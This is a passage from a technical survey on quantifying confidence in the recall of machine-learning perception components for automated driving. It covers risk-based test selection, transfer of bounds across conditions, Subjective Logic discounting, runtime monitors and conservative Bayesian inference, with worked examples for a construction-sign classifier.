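A team can't fill every gap at once, so it has to decide which images to examine first. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, proposes choosing them by risk. The protocol divides the data into slices, which are subsets such as night scenes or distant pedestrians, and gives each slice a weight that increases with

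severity × exposure × (1 / detectability) × overreliance

Severity is the possible harm from a miss, exposure is how plausible the condition is in the ODD, and detectability is how easily the model should cope with it. Overreliance is the danger that good average results lead people to trust the model too much. An image's risk score is the sum of its slices' weights, plus an optional term for signs of uncertainty. The team examines the highest-scoring images and reports the results, along with which slices still have too little data.

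Hüger used a language model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, to suggest slices, then reviewed the list by hand and kept six that simple software could recognise. The trial used YOLOv8n, a very small detector, and 1,000 images from the Zenseact Open Dataset. It compared three ways of choosing 200 images.

| Selection | Recall for pedestrians | Images with a miss in a risk slice |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5% | 34.0% |
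| Simple manual rules | 5.3% | 35.0% |
| Highest risk scores | 12.7% | 98.5% |

Most of the difference in the last column follows from the definition of a failure, so it overstates how well the risk scores find failures. A miss counts only in an image that belongs to a risk slice, and 634 of the 1,000 images belong to none. Random selection could therefore be expected to reach at most about 37%, and it reached 34%. More than nine in ten of the risk-slice images selected at random thus contained a missed pedestrian. The scores concentrated the selection on those slices but hardly improved the choice within them.

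The recall column is more surprising, because recall is highest on the images that should be hardest. Hüger explains that these images contain more pedestrians and more cases where the detector found at least one of them. The software used the detector's own output to identify occluded pedestrians, small pedestrians and crowds, so none of these three slices could include an image in which the detector missed everyone. The selection therefore tends to leave out the images with the most complete failures, and recall measured on it is not a lower bound.

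The protocol also can't find conditions that the data don't contain. Only two of the 1,000 images showed night scenes and three showed glare, and none of the glare images were among the 200 with the highest scores. Hüger gave glare and blur lower weights partly because they were less frequent in these images. This weighting works against the protocol's purpose, because a condition loses priority when the dataset happens to lack it.

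The reporting rule is useful even without the scores. A report on the sign classifier might read, "recall at least 96.5% in clear and rainy weather by day; no evidence for snow or fog". This doesn't lower the estimate, but it lists the conditions to which L applies, which the safety engineer needs in order to use the c × L bound.

### Does a bound carry over to another condition?

One way to fill a gap is to argue that the untested condition is similar to a tested one, but a statistical guarantee may not carry over. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, examined whether it does for detectors that find cars in lidar data. Their target limits false detections, not misses, so the results concern precision more than recall, but the same question applies to both.

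Each detector consists of four separately trained PointPillars networks. A detection counts only if at least three of them agree on it. The researchers calculated each detection's uncertainty either from how much the networks' boxes disagree or from how confident the networks are that a car is there. The system rejects detections whose uncertainty is above a threshold. The performance target is a limit on the share of wrong detections among those it accepts, averaged over frames.

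Their applicability test has three steps:

1. Using data from one condition, such as clear weather, choose a threshold that meets the target with 95% confidence.
2. Apply the same threshold to separate data from another condition, such as rain.
3. Calculate a 95% interval for the share of wrong detections there and compare it with the limit.

| Interval in the new condition | Outcome |
|---|---|
| At or below the limit | The target is applicable |
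| Entirely above the limit | The target is not applicable |
| On both sides of the limit | Not determined |

"Not determined" means that the question can't be answered from the data. It doesn't count as a pass, and Patel and Jung recommend treating the condition as unverified.

They used two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, and moved thresholds between near and far objects, between clear weather and rain, and between the two datasets. They fixed target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in advance, along with looser limits of 5% and 10% for exploration. To check whether the results depended on the data split, they repeated it five times.

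With every frame counted as independent, many guarantees failed to carry over. At the 1% limit, moving one kind of threshold from nuScenes to KITTI made the target not applicable in all five divisions. Changes of distance did so in some divisions, and rain did so in none. At the 10% limit, moving a threshold to far objects or into rain made the target not applicable in at least four of the five divisions, for at least one of the two uncertainty measures. The following table shows how the detections changed in three of these cases. Separation is the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the uncertainty score distinguishes correct from wrong detections (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

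| Change of condition | Share of wrong detections before rejection | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 34% → 76% | 0.915 → 0.845 |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 19% → 51% | 0.729 → 0.655 |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 33% → 42% | 0.844 → 0.856 |

In rain, the uncertainty score separated correct from wrong detections as well as it did in clear weather, but the detector made more mistakes. After rejection, the average share of wrong detections rose from 9% to 17%. A developer who checked only the separation would have concluded that rain was harmless. The rainy recordings also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic, so rain may not be the cause of the increase.

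Some thresholds did meet the 1% limit in the new condition, but they kept at most 29% of the correct detections, and in some cases almost none. A frame in which the system accepts nothing counts as having no wrong detections, so a system that rejects everything would meet the target. On nuScenes, the detector found only 40% of the labelled cars before any rejection. If it kept 29% of those, the vehicle would detect about one in nine of the labelled cars. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target that limits missed objects.

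Counting recorded sequences instead of frames as the independent units reduced the number of decided cases from 168 to five out of 240. A case was decided if the outcome was either applicable or not applicable. All five were applicable at the loose 10% limit.

This follows from the zero-miss rule. At the 1% limit, each condition needs at least 299 independent sequences without a wrong detection to choose a threshold, and another 368 to test it. The nuScenes validation set has 150 sequences, of which 24 show rain in daylight, and KITTI has 45. Neither dataset is large enough to show that any of the three target limits was met, even with a perfect detector. The guarantee's failures to carry over are unproven for the same reason, so the experiment leaves open whether it holds in rain.

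The same arithmetic applies to recall. To show with 95% confidence that the classifier recognises at least 95% of construction signs in fog, a team must test it on 59 independent signs in fog without a miss. Doing this for each of the 12 situations in the small ODD takes 708 signs. For 95% confidence that all 12 claims hold at once, each situation needs 107 signs, or 1,284 in total. A random sample of that size from the road would contain only about 39 signs in fog, so the team would have to collect foggy examples deliberately.

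The team can deliberately collect signs in fog to get a bound for fog alone, but it must then weight the result by how often fog occurs on the road, not by fog's share of the test. If it can't find enough signs in fog, it can exclude fog from the ODD. That removes the gap only if the vehicle reliably detects fog and stops using the highway pilot. Any sign the vehicle encounters in undetected fog still counts towards 1 − c.

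## How can the separate doubts be combined into one value?

The doubts about the measured 98% come in different units. Sample size is counted in images, calibration is measured as a squared error, and coverage is a share of conditions or of signs. Combining all three into a single recall value requires deciding how much of one is equivalent to how much of another. Herd and Burton do this with Subjective Logic, which converts every measurement into the same form. Their published figures contain two errors, but correcting them changes the result by only about one percentage point, except when the gap in coverage is large. The bigger problem is that the rate at which the method converts one doubt into another has no statistical justification. Multiplying separate bounds is simpler and easier to defend.

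### From counts to an opinion

As in CUBICS, an opinion about a yes-or-no question consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, plus a base rate a. With r results in favour and s against, b = r/(r + s + W), d = s/(r + s + W) and u = W/(r + s + W). The constant W determines how quickly evidence reduces the uncertainty. Herd and Burton use the common value of 2, which is the number of possible answers, and note that the right choice depends on the application. With W = 2, the uncertainty is 1 before any results arrive, 0.5 after two results and 0.004 after 480.

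Every opinion with some uncertainty corresponds to a Beta distribution with the parameters

α = r + a × W

β = s + (1 − a) × W

For a = 0.5 and W = 2, the classifier's 470 hits and 10 misses give the opinion (0.975, 0.021, 0.004). This opinion corresponds to Beta(471, 11), the same posterior that a uniform prior gives. So far, Subjective Logic is only a different notation for the usual Bayesian calculation.

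### Trust discounting

The notation becomes useful when one measurement casts doubt on another. Suppose agent A reports an opinion about the recall, and agent B has an opinion about how trustworthy A is. If B trusts A completely, B adopts A's opinion unchanged. If B doesn't trust A at all, A's report tells B nothing. Trust discounting covers the cases in between:

new belief = b(B) × b(A)

new disbelief = b(B) × d(A)

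new uncertainty = d(B) + u(B) + b(B) × u(A)

Belief and disbelief shrink by the same factor, and everything they lose becomes uncertainty. B's distrust of A also becomes uncertainty, because an unreliable report of high recall doesn't prove that the recall is low.

Subjective Logic has several operators of this kind. Herd and Burton chose this one because two of the others model trust between people, and a third also uses the base rate, which they considered irrelevant here.

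In the example, A's opinion is about the recall and B's is about the classifier's calibration. B's disbelief is the sum of squared errors behind the Brier score divided by n + W, where n is the number of images. B's uncertainty is W / (n + W), and the rest is belief. A third agent, C, can discount the result again for dataset coverage. C's belief is roughly the share of combinations of conditions that the test images cover. More agents can discount the result for other doubts in the same way.

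### The sign example, recalculated

The sum of squared errors for the 480 construction signs is 2.148, and Herd and Burton give the calibration opinion as (0.995, 0.004, 0.0002). The discounted recall opinion is then

belief = 0.995 × 0.975 = 0.971

disbelief = 0.995 × 0.021 = 0.021

uncertainty = 0.0045 + 0.0002 + 0.995 × 0.0041 = 0.009

They round the uncertainty to 0.01. The corresponding Beta distribution is wider than the first one, and the lower end of their interval falls from 95.6% to 94%.

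They had no measurement of coverage, so they tried a range of values. The lower end stayed at 94% as long as coverage was at least 99.9%. It fell to 91% at 99% coverage and to 70% at 90%. (Their chart plots the loss of coverage as a fraction, although the label on the axis reads "in percent".)

The first slip is the interval label. Like the 95.6%, all of these lower ends match central 99% intervals, not 95% ones. The second slip is the calibration uncertainty, which is printed as 0.0002. With 480 images, the paper's formula gives 2/482 = 0.004. The printed value fits a calculation with all 12,629 test images, most of which don't show construction signs.

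| Doubts included | Published lower end | Central 95%, calibration uncertainty 0.0002 | Central 95%, calibration uncertainty 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 95.6% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Also calibration | 94% | 95.1% | 94.3% |
| Also a 1% loss of coverage | 91% | 93.1% | 92.3% |
| Also a 10% loss of coverage | 70% | about 78% | about 77% |

The middle column matches the values that Fraunhofer IKS published for the first two steps, 96% and about 95%. The institute's article therefore seems to use the correct interval with the smaller calibration uncertainty.

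Of the two errors, the wider interval made the published bound too low, and the smaller uncertainty made it too high. Correcting both gives a bound of 94.3% after calibration, close to the original 94%. The original figure therefore still holds if one accepts both the method and the deduction for calibration. However, that deduction has no good justification for a recall obtained by counting.

### How many images is a doubt worth?

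An opinion's uncertainty can be converted back into an amount of evidence. Solving the formula for u gives

implied evidence count = W / u − W

For the original recall opinion, this is 480, the number of images. Each discount reduces it. These counts use the published calibration uncertainty:

| Doubts included | Uncertainty | Implied evidence count |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 0.0041 | 480 |
| Also calibration | 0.0087 | about 227 |
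| Also a 1% loss of coverage | 0.0187 | about 105 |
| Also a 10% loss of coverage | 0.108 | about 17 |

The ratio of hits to misses stays the same throughout. After calibration, the result is equivalent to a test with 222 hits and about five misses. Herd and Burton describe a Brier score of 0.004 as "fairly good calibration", yet it reduces the evidence by more than half. With the corrected uncertainty of 0.004, the reduction is about two thirds, leaving 155 images.

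Subtracting 253 images for this Brier score, rather than 20 or 400, has no clear justification. The number comes from adding a squared error to a quantity that stands for missing evidence. Both lie between 0 and 1, but that doesn't make a squared error of 0.004 equivalent to having only 480 images.

The conversion can give a strangely low value because it limits the implied evidence count, however large the test. If B's belief falls short of 1 by δ, the count can never exceed W/δ − W, which is 198 for a 1% loss of coverage. If a classifier recognises 97.9% of a million independent test signs, and 1% of the signs on the road are in untested conditions, discounting gives a lower end of 94.8%. This is below the recall of about 96.9% that the classifier would have if it missed every sign in those untested conditions.

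Even perfect coverage can lower the result. The seven conditions in Herd and Burton's ODD form 167 pairs. If the test images cover all of them, the formula with W = 2 gives a belief in the coverage of 167/169 = 98.8%. Discounting with this value reduces the count from 227 to 96 and the lower end of the 95% interval from 95.1% to 92.7%. Herd and Burton say it is debatable whether W belongs in the coverage formula, and that engineers who are fairly certain of their list of conditions may leave it out.

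The base rate also matters more than they suggest. They leave it out of their opinions because it "will not be relevant for the analysis", which is true as long as the uncertainty is small. With a 10% loss of coverage, the lower end is about 71% for a base rate of 0.1, 78% for 0.5 and 86% for 0.9. The choice of base rate, which the tests can't check, then shifts the result by up to 15 points.

### A gap in the data or a worthless test

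The c × L bound assumes that the classifier misses every sign in the gap. Starting from the published 94%, it gives about 93% for a 1% gap and 85% for a 10% gap. Discounting gives 91% and 70%, which are below this worst case. This suggests that discounting measures something other than a gap.

"99% trust" in a test could mean that there is a 1% chance that the whole test is worthless, for example because someone mixed up the files, and a 99% chance that it is sound. If it is worthless, it provides no information about the recall. A 1% gap in coverage is a different kind of doubt, because the test is then certainly sound for 99% of the signs and certainly provides no information about the rest.

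Both can be calculated exactly. The table below starts from the 96.2% bound for sample size, leaves out calibration, and shows the lower end at the same level.

| Meaning of the doubt | Doubt of 1% | Doubt of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier misses every sign in a gap of this size | 95.2% | about 87% |
| The whole test may be worthless, with this probability | 96.0% | 25% |
| Trust discounting | 94.0% | about 78% |

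The second row uses a mixture of two distributions, Beta(471, 11) for a sound test and a uniform distribution for a worthless one. A 1% probability that the test is worthless hardly affects the bound, because the bound already leaves out 2.5% of cases. At 10%, the possibility of a worthless test determines the bound completely.

Trust discounting gives the same mean as this mixture, 97.2% for a doubt of 1%, but it replaces the mixture with a single smooth Beta distribution that has different tails. This matters little for a best guess, but a conservative value depends on the lower tail, which discounting gets wrong. When the test may be worthless, discounting makes the conservative value two points too low at a doubt of 1% and more than 50 points too high at a doubt of 10%.

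Herd and Burton speak only of "subjective trust" and leave open how well the distributions "capture the actual statistical uncertainty". Nobody has shown that the true recall exceeds such values in 95% of cases, so the 94% is not a 95% confidence bound in the usual sense.

The same criticism applies to much of the field. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, knew of little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results when safety practitioners used it. They observed that proponents usually present an example with a plausible result instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study. The sign classifier is such an example. A proper test would apply the method to many models whose recall on the road later became known, and count how often the reported value was too high.

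### From discounting to deduction

The Fraunhofer group extended the approach in the same year. In *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) shifted the focus from the metric to the safety requirement it is supposed to support. They asked how the two are related, how engineers should choose the metric's target value, and how much confidence a result provides that the function meets the requirement. Their method combines opinions about the function's properties with opinions about the evidence for those properties.

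A companion paper replaces discounting with a different operation. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, start from the contract between assumptions and guarantees and ask three things. How likely is it that the assumptions hold? How well does the classifier perform if they do? And how well does the system cope if they don't? Ordinary probability theory combines the answers as

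P(guarantee) = P(assumptions hold) × P(guarantee if they hold) + P(assumptions fail) × P(guarantee if they fail)

Conditional deduction is the Subjective Logic version of this formula, with an opinion in place of each probability. It suits gaps in the test data better than discounting does, because it treats performance outside the tested conditions separately.

Herd, Zacchi and Burton again use a classifier for construction signs as their example, this time with 500 hits and 10 misses. The assumptions are that the camera works properly and that the weather is as specified. They had no measurements for these, so they rated them "very likely" true with "high confidence" and read the corresponding numbers off a standard scale. They treated the system's performance when the assumptions fail as completely unknown.

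| Opinion | Belief, disbelief, uncertainty | Expected value | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall if the assumptions hold | 0.977, 0.02, 0.004 | 97.9% | 96.4% |
| The assumptions hold | 0.874, 0.051, 0.075 | 91.1% | 78% |
| Guarantee if the assumptions fail | 0, 0, 1 | 50% | 2.5% |
| Guarantee overall | 0.89, 0.018, 0.092 | 98% | 89.6% |

These are central 95% intervals, so the earlier error does not recur. The last row is surprising. The expected values in the other rows give 0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5 = 94%, but the published result is 98%, a fraction of a point above even the expected recall under good conditions.

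The base rate accounts for the difference. The first three opinions use 0.5, but the published result fits only a base rate of about 0.98 for the combined opinion. Deduction can derive the combined base rate from the conditional opinions, and here only the opinion for good conditions contains any evidence. In effect, the calculation gives the system the same performance when the assumptions fail as when they hold. With a base rate of 0.5, the same belief, disbelief and uncertainty would give an expected value of 94% and a lower end of about 80%.

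If the system fails whenever its assumptions don't hold, the two lower ends multiply to 0.78 × 0.964 = 75%. The published 89.6% is therefore not conservative for a system whose performance outside its assumptions is unknown. Stating the third opinion explicitly still helps, because a reviewer can see that the evidence is missing and insist on a pessimistic value.

Later work from the group builds on the same ideas. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025) added defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, and showed how their effects spread through an argument. CUBICS uses deduction to combine its estimates for separate situations. It has evidence for most of these situations, so the base-rate problem is much smaller.

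### Multiplying bounds and adding the chances of error

A team can also avoid opinions altogether, derive a separate bound for each quantity, and combine the bounds with ordinary arithmetic. At worst, the bounds' chances of being wrong add up, whether or not the errors are related, so the combined bound has a confidence level of at least

1 − (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₖ)

where δᵢ is the error probability of bound i.

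For the sign classifier, suppose for simplicity that the 480 images are independent. The recall in tested conditions is then at least 96.2% with 97.5% confidence. To find out how many signs stand in such conditions, the team takes a fresh random sample of 480 signs from the road, and all of them turn out to be in tested situations. By the zero-miss rule, the share of such signs is at least 0.025^(1/480) = 99.2%, also with 97.5% confidence. The product is

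0.962 × 0.992 = 95.5%

with at least 95% confidence.

This calculation combines the doubts without converting one kind into another. The gap lowers the value by at most the share of signs that fall in it, because those signs may go unrecognised. If a reviewer objects to the 99.2%, the team can collect more signs, whereas there is nothing to measure if the objection is to the discount for the Brier score.

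Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call adding error probabilities the "sum of doubts". They no longer recommend it for general use, because it always gives very low confidence in the top claim of a large safety case. For example, ten claims with 95% confidence each guarantee only 50% confidence that all ten are true. They still consider it appropriate for certain steps in an argument. A recall bound needs only two or three claims, so adding their doubts loses little confidence. For the sign classifier, assuming independent errors would raise the guarantee only from 95% to 95.06%.

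Bloomfield and Rushby also describe a case in which doubts can be multiplied together. If testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an independent analysis gives 90% confidence in the same claim, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%. Multiplying works here only because either method alone could establish the claim. If the two methods overlap completely, the confidence stays at 95%. The conclusion needs both the recall claim and the coverage claim, so multiplying their doubts would be a mistake.

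They also reject methods based on Subjective Logic for their own kind of safety case. They think engineers should first establish that an argument is logically sound and only then calculate its strength, whereas these methods are meant to do both at once. This disagreement is about whole safety cases and matters less for adjusting a single metric.

### Adding the effect of a runtime monitor

All the calculations so far can only lower the measured value. But a vehicle may also contain a monitor that detects when the classifier's answer is unreliable, which makes some misses harmless. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) combines such a monitor with test results, use outside the intended conditions and wrong labels.

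Their example is a component that recognises stop signs on public roads in Germany. A failure counts as dangerous if the component misses a sign without warning the rest of the system, and this may happen for at most 0.2% of signs. The required confidence is 99.99%. The calculation uses three quantities:

- t is an upper bound on the share of signs the component misses in the test.
- o is the share of signs it meets outside its intended conditions, for example across the French border or after a change in the design of stop signs.
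- m is a lower bound on the share of misses that the monitor detects.

The chance of a dangerous failure is then at most

t × (1 − o − m) + o

The exact factor, (1 − o) × (1 − m), is larger by o × m, which is negligible here. Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails outside the intended conditions. Without a monitor, their formula is the c × L bound expressed in failures instead of successes.

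They assume that o is 0.05%, based on vehicle fleet data and expert judgement. This share grows over time as signs and surroundings change, so the calculation holds only for a certain date. They also assume that the monitor detects 85 of about 200 misses. That is 42.5%, but the lower bound at 99.99% confidence is 30%.

The right-hand column below allows for wrong labels. Kläs and colleagues assume that 0.1% of the labels are wrong and that each of them hides a dangerous miss, so they subtract the full 0.1%.

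| Included in the calculation | Largest permissible t | With 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test results alone | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Use outside the intended conditions | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Also the monitor | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Also a GPS check for leaving Germany | 0.25% | 0.15% |

If only the test results are considered, the component must miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 test images to meet the requirement. Accounting for wrong labels lowers that limit to fewer than 64. A tiny share of wrong labels has a greater effect than use outside the intended conditions because the requirement is so strict.

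Kläs and colleagues count a detection method only if its reliability can be measured. They include the GPS check because its reliability is easy to estimate. They also recommend using software that learns to recognise unfamiliar images, but they leave it out of the calculation because measuring how often it works would require a representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions, which nobody has.

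Their treatment of confidence needs a correction. The formula combines a bound on misses with a bound on detection, each at 99.99% confidence, and they assign the result the same confidence. Because the two doubts can add up, the guaranteed confidence is only 99.98%, and less if the expert estimate of o could also be wrong. The difference hardly matters at such high confidence levels, but with two 95% bounds, the guarantee would fall to 90%.

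Combining bounds also wastes evidence when the team could count the final outcome directly. Suppose a monitor had flagged six of the sign classifier's ten misses, and the highway pilot handed control back to the driver after each flag. With separate bounds at 97.5% confidence, the classifier misses at most 3.8% of signs and the monitor catches at least 26% of the misses. At most 2.8% of signs would go both unrecognised and unflagged, so the pilot would respond correctly to at least 97.2%. If the team instead counted the four unflagged misses in 480 images directly, the exact lower bound would be 98.1%, with the same overall confidence of 95%. This assumes that the images are independent and that nobody tuned the monitor on them. The team would also have to count how often the monitor raises a flag when there is no construction sign, because every false alarm hands control to the driver unnecessarily.

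## Can a cautious-looking estimate still be too optimistic?

Trust discounting lowers the measured recall, but the result is still far too high when the whole test may be worthless. Bayesian bounds can also be too optimistic if the prior only looks cautious. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) addresses this problem by using the least favourable prior consistent with the beliefs that the assessor can support with evidence. Researchers first developed it for systems such as nuclear reactor protection, which must pass their tests without a failure. But its guarantee covers only one claim at a time and depends on the statistical model.

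### A flat prior is not a cautious one

A uniform prior on the miss rate can still make an estimate too optimistic, even though it gives only a 1% probability to a miss rate of 1% or less before the test. It spreads the other 99% evenly over miss rates up to 100%, and a few images are enough to detect a classifier that misses half of all signs. A miss rate just above 1% is much harder to detect, and the uniform prior gives very little weight to that case.

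Suppose a team wants 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1%, and its test contains no misses. With a uniform prior, 298 detections are enough. If the team keeps only one feature of that prior, the 0.1% probability that the miss rate is at most 0.1%, and assumes the least favourable case for the rest, the same claim takes 1,089 detections. The difference comes entirely from the shape of the uniform prior, for which the team had no evidence.

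Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, found a larger difference for another claim, that safety software has a 99% probability of handling its next 46 demands correctly. With a uniform prior, the software must first handle 4,602 demands without failure. When they kept only three probabilities from this prior (that the failure rate is below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, or above one in 10,000), the requirement rose to 46,861 demands. If the software fails once, the totals are 9,229 demands with the full prior and 52,320 with only the three probabilities.

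They also discuss the practice of repairing software after it fails a test and restarting the count from zero. This looks strict because it discards the earlier successes, but it also discards the failure. With a uniform prior, software that fails on its 100th demand would pass after 4,702 demands in total. If the team counts the failure and assumes that the repair changed nothing, the total rises to 9,229. A team that retrains a sign classifier after a miss and starts a new test must also choose whether to count the miss.

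### Deriving the least favourable prior

Let x be the miss rate. Before the test, the assessor has confidence a that x is at most ε, and has no other justified belief. The classifier then detects n independent signs without a miss, which has probability (1 − x)^n. The assessor wants to know how confident to be that x is at most b, where b is larger than ε. By Bayes' rule,

confidence = G / (G + B)

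G is the contribution of miss rates up to b, each weighted by its prior probability times (1 − x)^n. B is the same sum for miss rates above b. The least favourable prior makes G as small and B as large as possible:

1. The share a must stay at or below ε. In that range (1 − x)^n is smallest at ε, so this share contributes at least a(1 − ε)^n to G.
2. The remaining share, 1 − a, lies above ε. Any of it between ε and b would increase G, so the worst prior puts all of it above b.
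3. Above b, (1 − x)^n is largest right next to b, so B is at most (1 − a)(1 − b)^n.

Whatever the assessor's full prior looks like, the confidence is therefore at least

a(1 − ε)^n / [a(1 − ε)^n + (1 − a)(1 − b)^n]

Take a = 0.9, ε = 0.001 and b = 0.01. For 95% confidence, 0.9 × 0.999^n must be at least 19 times 0.1 × 0.99^n, so

n ≥ ln(19/9) / ln(0.999/0.99) = 82.6

and 83 detections are enough. The zero-miss rule, which uses no prior knowledge, requires 299.

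### What the saving rests on

The assessor was already 90% confident before the first image, and the 83 detections only halve the remaining doubt, from 10% to 5%. A classifier with a miss rate of exactly 1% would pass a test of 83 signs 43% of the time, compared with 5% for a test of 299. Most of the assurance therefore comes from the prior belief, and the requirement changes quickly if that belief is weaker:

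| Prior confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.1% | Detections needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 75% | 204 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 10% | 569 |

CBI needs more detections than the zero-miss rule when prior confidence is below about 56% or when the claimed miss rate is close to ε. With the same 90% prior confidence, CBI needs 7,465 detections to show that the miss rate is at most 0.11%, while the zero-miss rule needs 2,722. CBI cannot support a claim stricter than ε, however long the test, because the prior belief allows the miss rate to be ε itself.

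The 90% confidence needs evidence from outside the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests simulations, the record of similar systems, and the verification of a simple safety subsystem that doesn't rely on machine learning. A perception model on its own rarely has such support. Herd and Burton's classifier missed 2% of its test images, so 90% confidence in a miss rate of at most 0.1% would be hard to defend for a similar classifier.

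### Cautious about the wrong quantity

Zhao and colleagues used CBI to calculate how many miles automated vehicles must drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers, who caused 1.09 per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. The RAND Corporation had earlier calculated that 275 million miles without a fatality would show this with 95% confidence. Zhao and colleagues assumed that the developers aimed for a rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. With 90% prior confidence that the developers had succeeded, 69 million miles were enough, but with 10% prior confidence, 476 million were needed. A uniform prior gives almost the same answer as RAND's method, so it is too optimistic for an assessor with only 10% prior confidence.

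The study also warns against reusing a worst-case prior for a different quantity, because no prior is the worst for every quantity. One that maximises the expected failure rate can be optimistic about a bound on that rate. In the sign example, with a = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, and after two detections without a miss, the prior with the highest expected miss rate puts its remaining 10% of probability at a miss rate of about 34%. A classifier that poor would often have missed one of the two signs, so the calculation gives it little weight and produces 95.4% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1%, when the justified minimum is 90.2%.

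Evidence from an earlier version can also count for less than people expect. Suppose a vehicle has driven 69 million miles without a fatality in city A, which is enough for the claim there, and then moves to city B. If the assessor is certain that the vehicle is no less safe in B, it needs no further driving. Zhao and colleagues calculated that it needs another 19 million miles in B if the assessor is 99% confident, and 170 million if the assessor is 80% confident. The last figure is more than the vehicle needed in A because the assessor had strong evidence about the safety goal there but has only a comparison in B. The same calculation applies to a new software version that is "probably no worse" than the old one.

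### What happens after a miss

The simple formula assumes a test without misses, but Herd and Burton's classifier missed ten of 480 signs. With k misses, (1 − x)^n becomes x^k × (1 − x)^(n − k). If the assessor has stated only that the miss rate is probably low, the least favourable prior puts all the probability of a low rate at exactly zero. A classifier with a miss rate of zero cannot miss a sign, so the first miss rules out that possibility and the confidence drops to zero.

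To avoid this, the assessor must also justify a lowest possible miss rate. The result can depend heavily on this floor. Suppose that, before the test, an assessor of the sign classifier was 90% confident that its miss rate was at most 2%, and that the 480 images are independent. A uniform prior gives about 98.5% confidence that its recall is at least 96%. CBI gives the following:

| Lowest miss rate considered possible | Confidence that recall is at least 96% |
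|---|---|
| 1% | 94% |
| 0.5% | 15% |
| 0% | 0% |

Counterintuitively, allowing for a better classifier can reduce confidence in the actual one. If every classifier that meets the 2% goal misses only 0.5% of signs, such a classifier would typically miss two or three signs in 480, so ten misses would be very surprising. A classifier with a 4% miss rate would explain the ten misses better.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar effect on the required mileage. In one example, showing a rate of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles after a single fatality requires 1.15 billion miles with a uniform prior and 3.88 billion using CBI with 90% prior confidence. For a limit of 8.72 deaths per billion miles and 43 fatalities, the requirements are 6.4 billion and 78.9 billion miles. CBI requires much more driving in both cases, although the same prior belief reduced the required mileage by three quarters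 when there were no deaths.

### Doubts about independence

Every calculation so far treats the test results as independent. The effective sample size corrects for dependence if the team knows the correlation. CBI can instead include the assessor's doubt about whether the results are dependent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two unknowns, the overall failure probability x and the probability λ that a test fails given that the previous one failed. The results are independent if λ equals x, and successes and failures cluster if λ is larger.

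At the extreme, λ = 1, a system that passes its first test passes all the others. A system with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests. Real tests can come close to this if all the cases are easy or if the software that checks the results overlooks failures. For a sign classifier, this could happen with a long series of images of the same few well-lit signs.

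Let d be the prior probability that the results cluster. If the assessor rules out the opposite pattern, in which hits and misses tend to alternate, and d is no larger than 1 − a, the minimum confidence after n clean detections becomes

a(1 − ε)^n / [a(1 − ε)^n + (1 − a − d)(1 − b)^n + d(1 − b)]

The last term doesn't shrink as n grows, because more images of the same kind can't expose a classifier whose results are perfectly correlated. With the earlier values for a, ε and b, the confidence that the miss rate is at most 1% is:

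| Detections without a miss | Independence certain | 1% doubt | 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 95.0% | 94.4% | 92.1% |
| 300 | 99.3% | 97.9% | 92.8% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 97.1% | 87.0% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 81.9% | 47.5% |

With 1% doubt about the test, the team needs 100 detections instead of 83 to reach 95% confidence, and with 5% doubt it never reaches that level. In both cases the confidence eventually falls, even though the classifier hasn't missed a sign. Even a classifier with a miss rate of 0.1% would be expected to miss about three signs in 3,000, so the longer the perfect score lasts, the more likely it is that something is wrong with the test. If the doubt is 10% or more, at least as large as the prior doubt about the classifier itself, the confidence starts falling almost immediately and further testing doesn't help.

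In a second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), the same researchers give an example with 100,000 tests and no failures. If the tests are independent, the assessor can be 99% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.000047. With only a 0.35% prior probability of clustering, the bound rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher. (The paper calls this four orders of magnitude, but it is closer to three.)

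A few failures can help, because perfectly correlated tests would either all succeed or all fail, and a mixed result rules out perfect correlation. Confidence can then grow towards certainty, though only after many more successes. Confidence also never collapses if the system may be free of faults, since a fault-free system could pass any number of tests. Freedom from faults may be plausible for a simple reactor protection system, but hardly for a perception model.

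Assuming independence is sometimes reasonable. Salako and Zhao found that it made little difference to the result when the test was short and the prior evidence was strong. In a test without failures, suspecting that successes and failures tend to alternate made no visible difference either. However, their model is simple. It assumes that each result depends directly only on the previous one and that the strength of this dependence never changes, so it would be a poor fit for a vehicle that drives into fog for an hour.

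### When the log omits the type of failure

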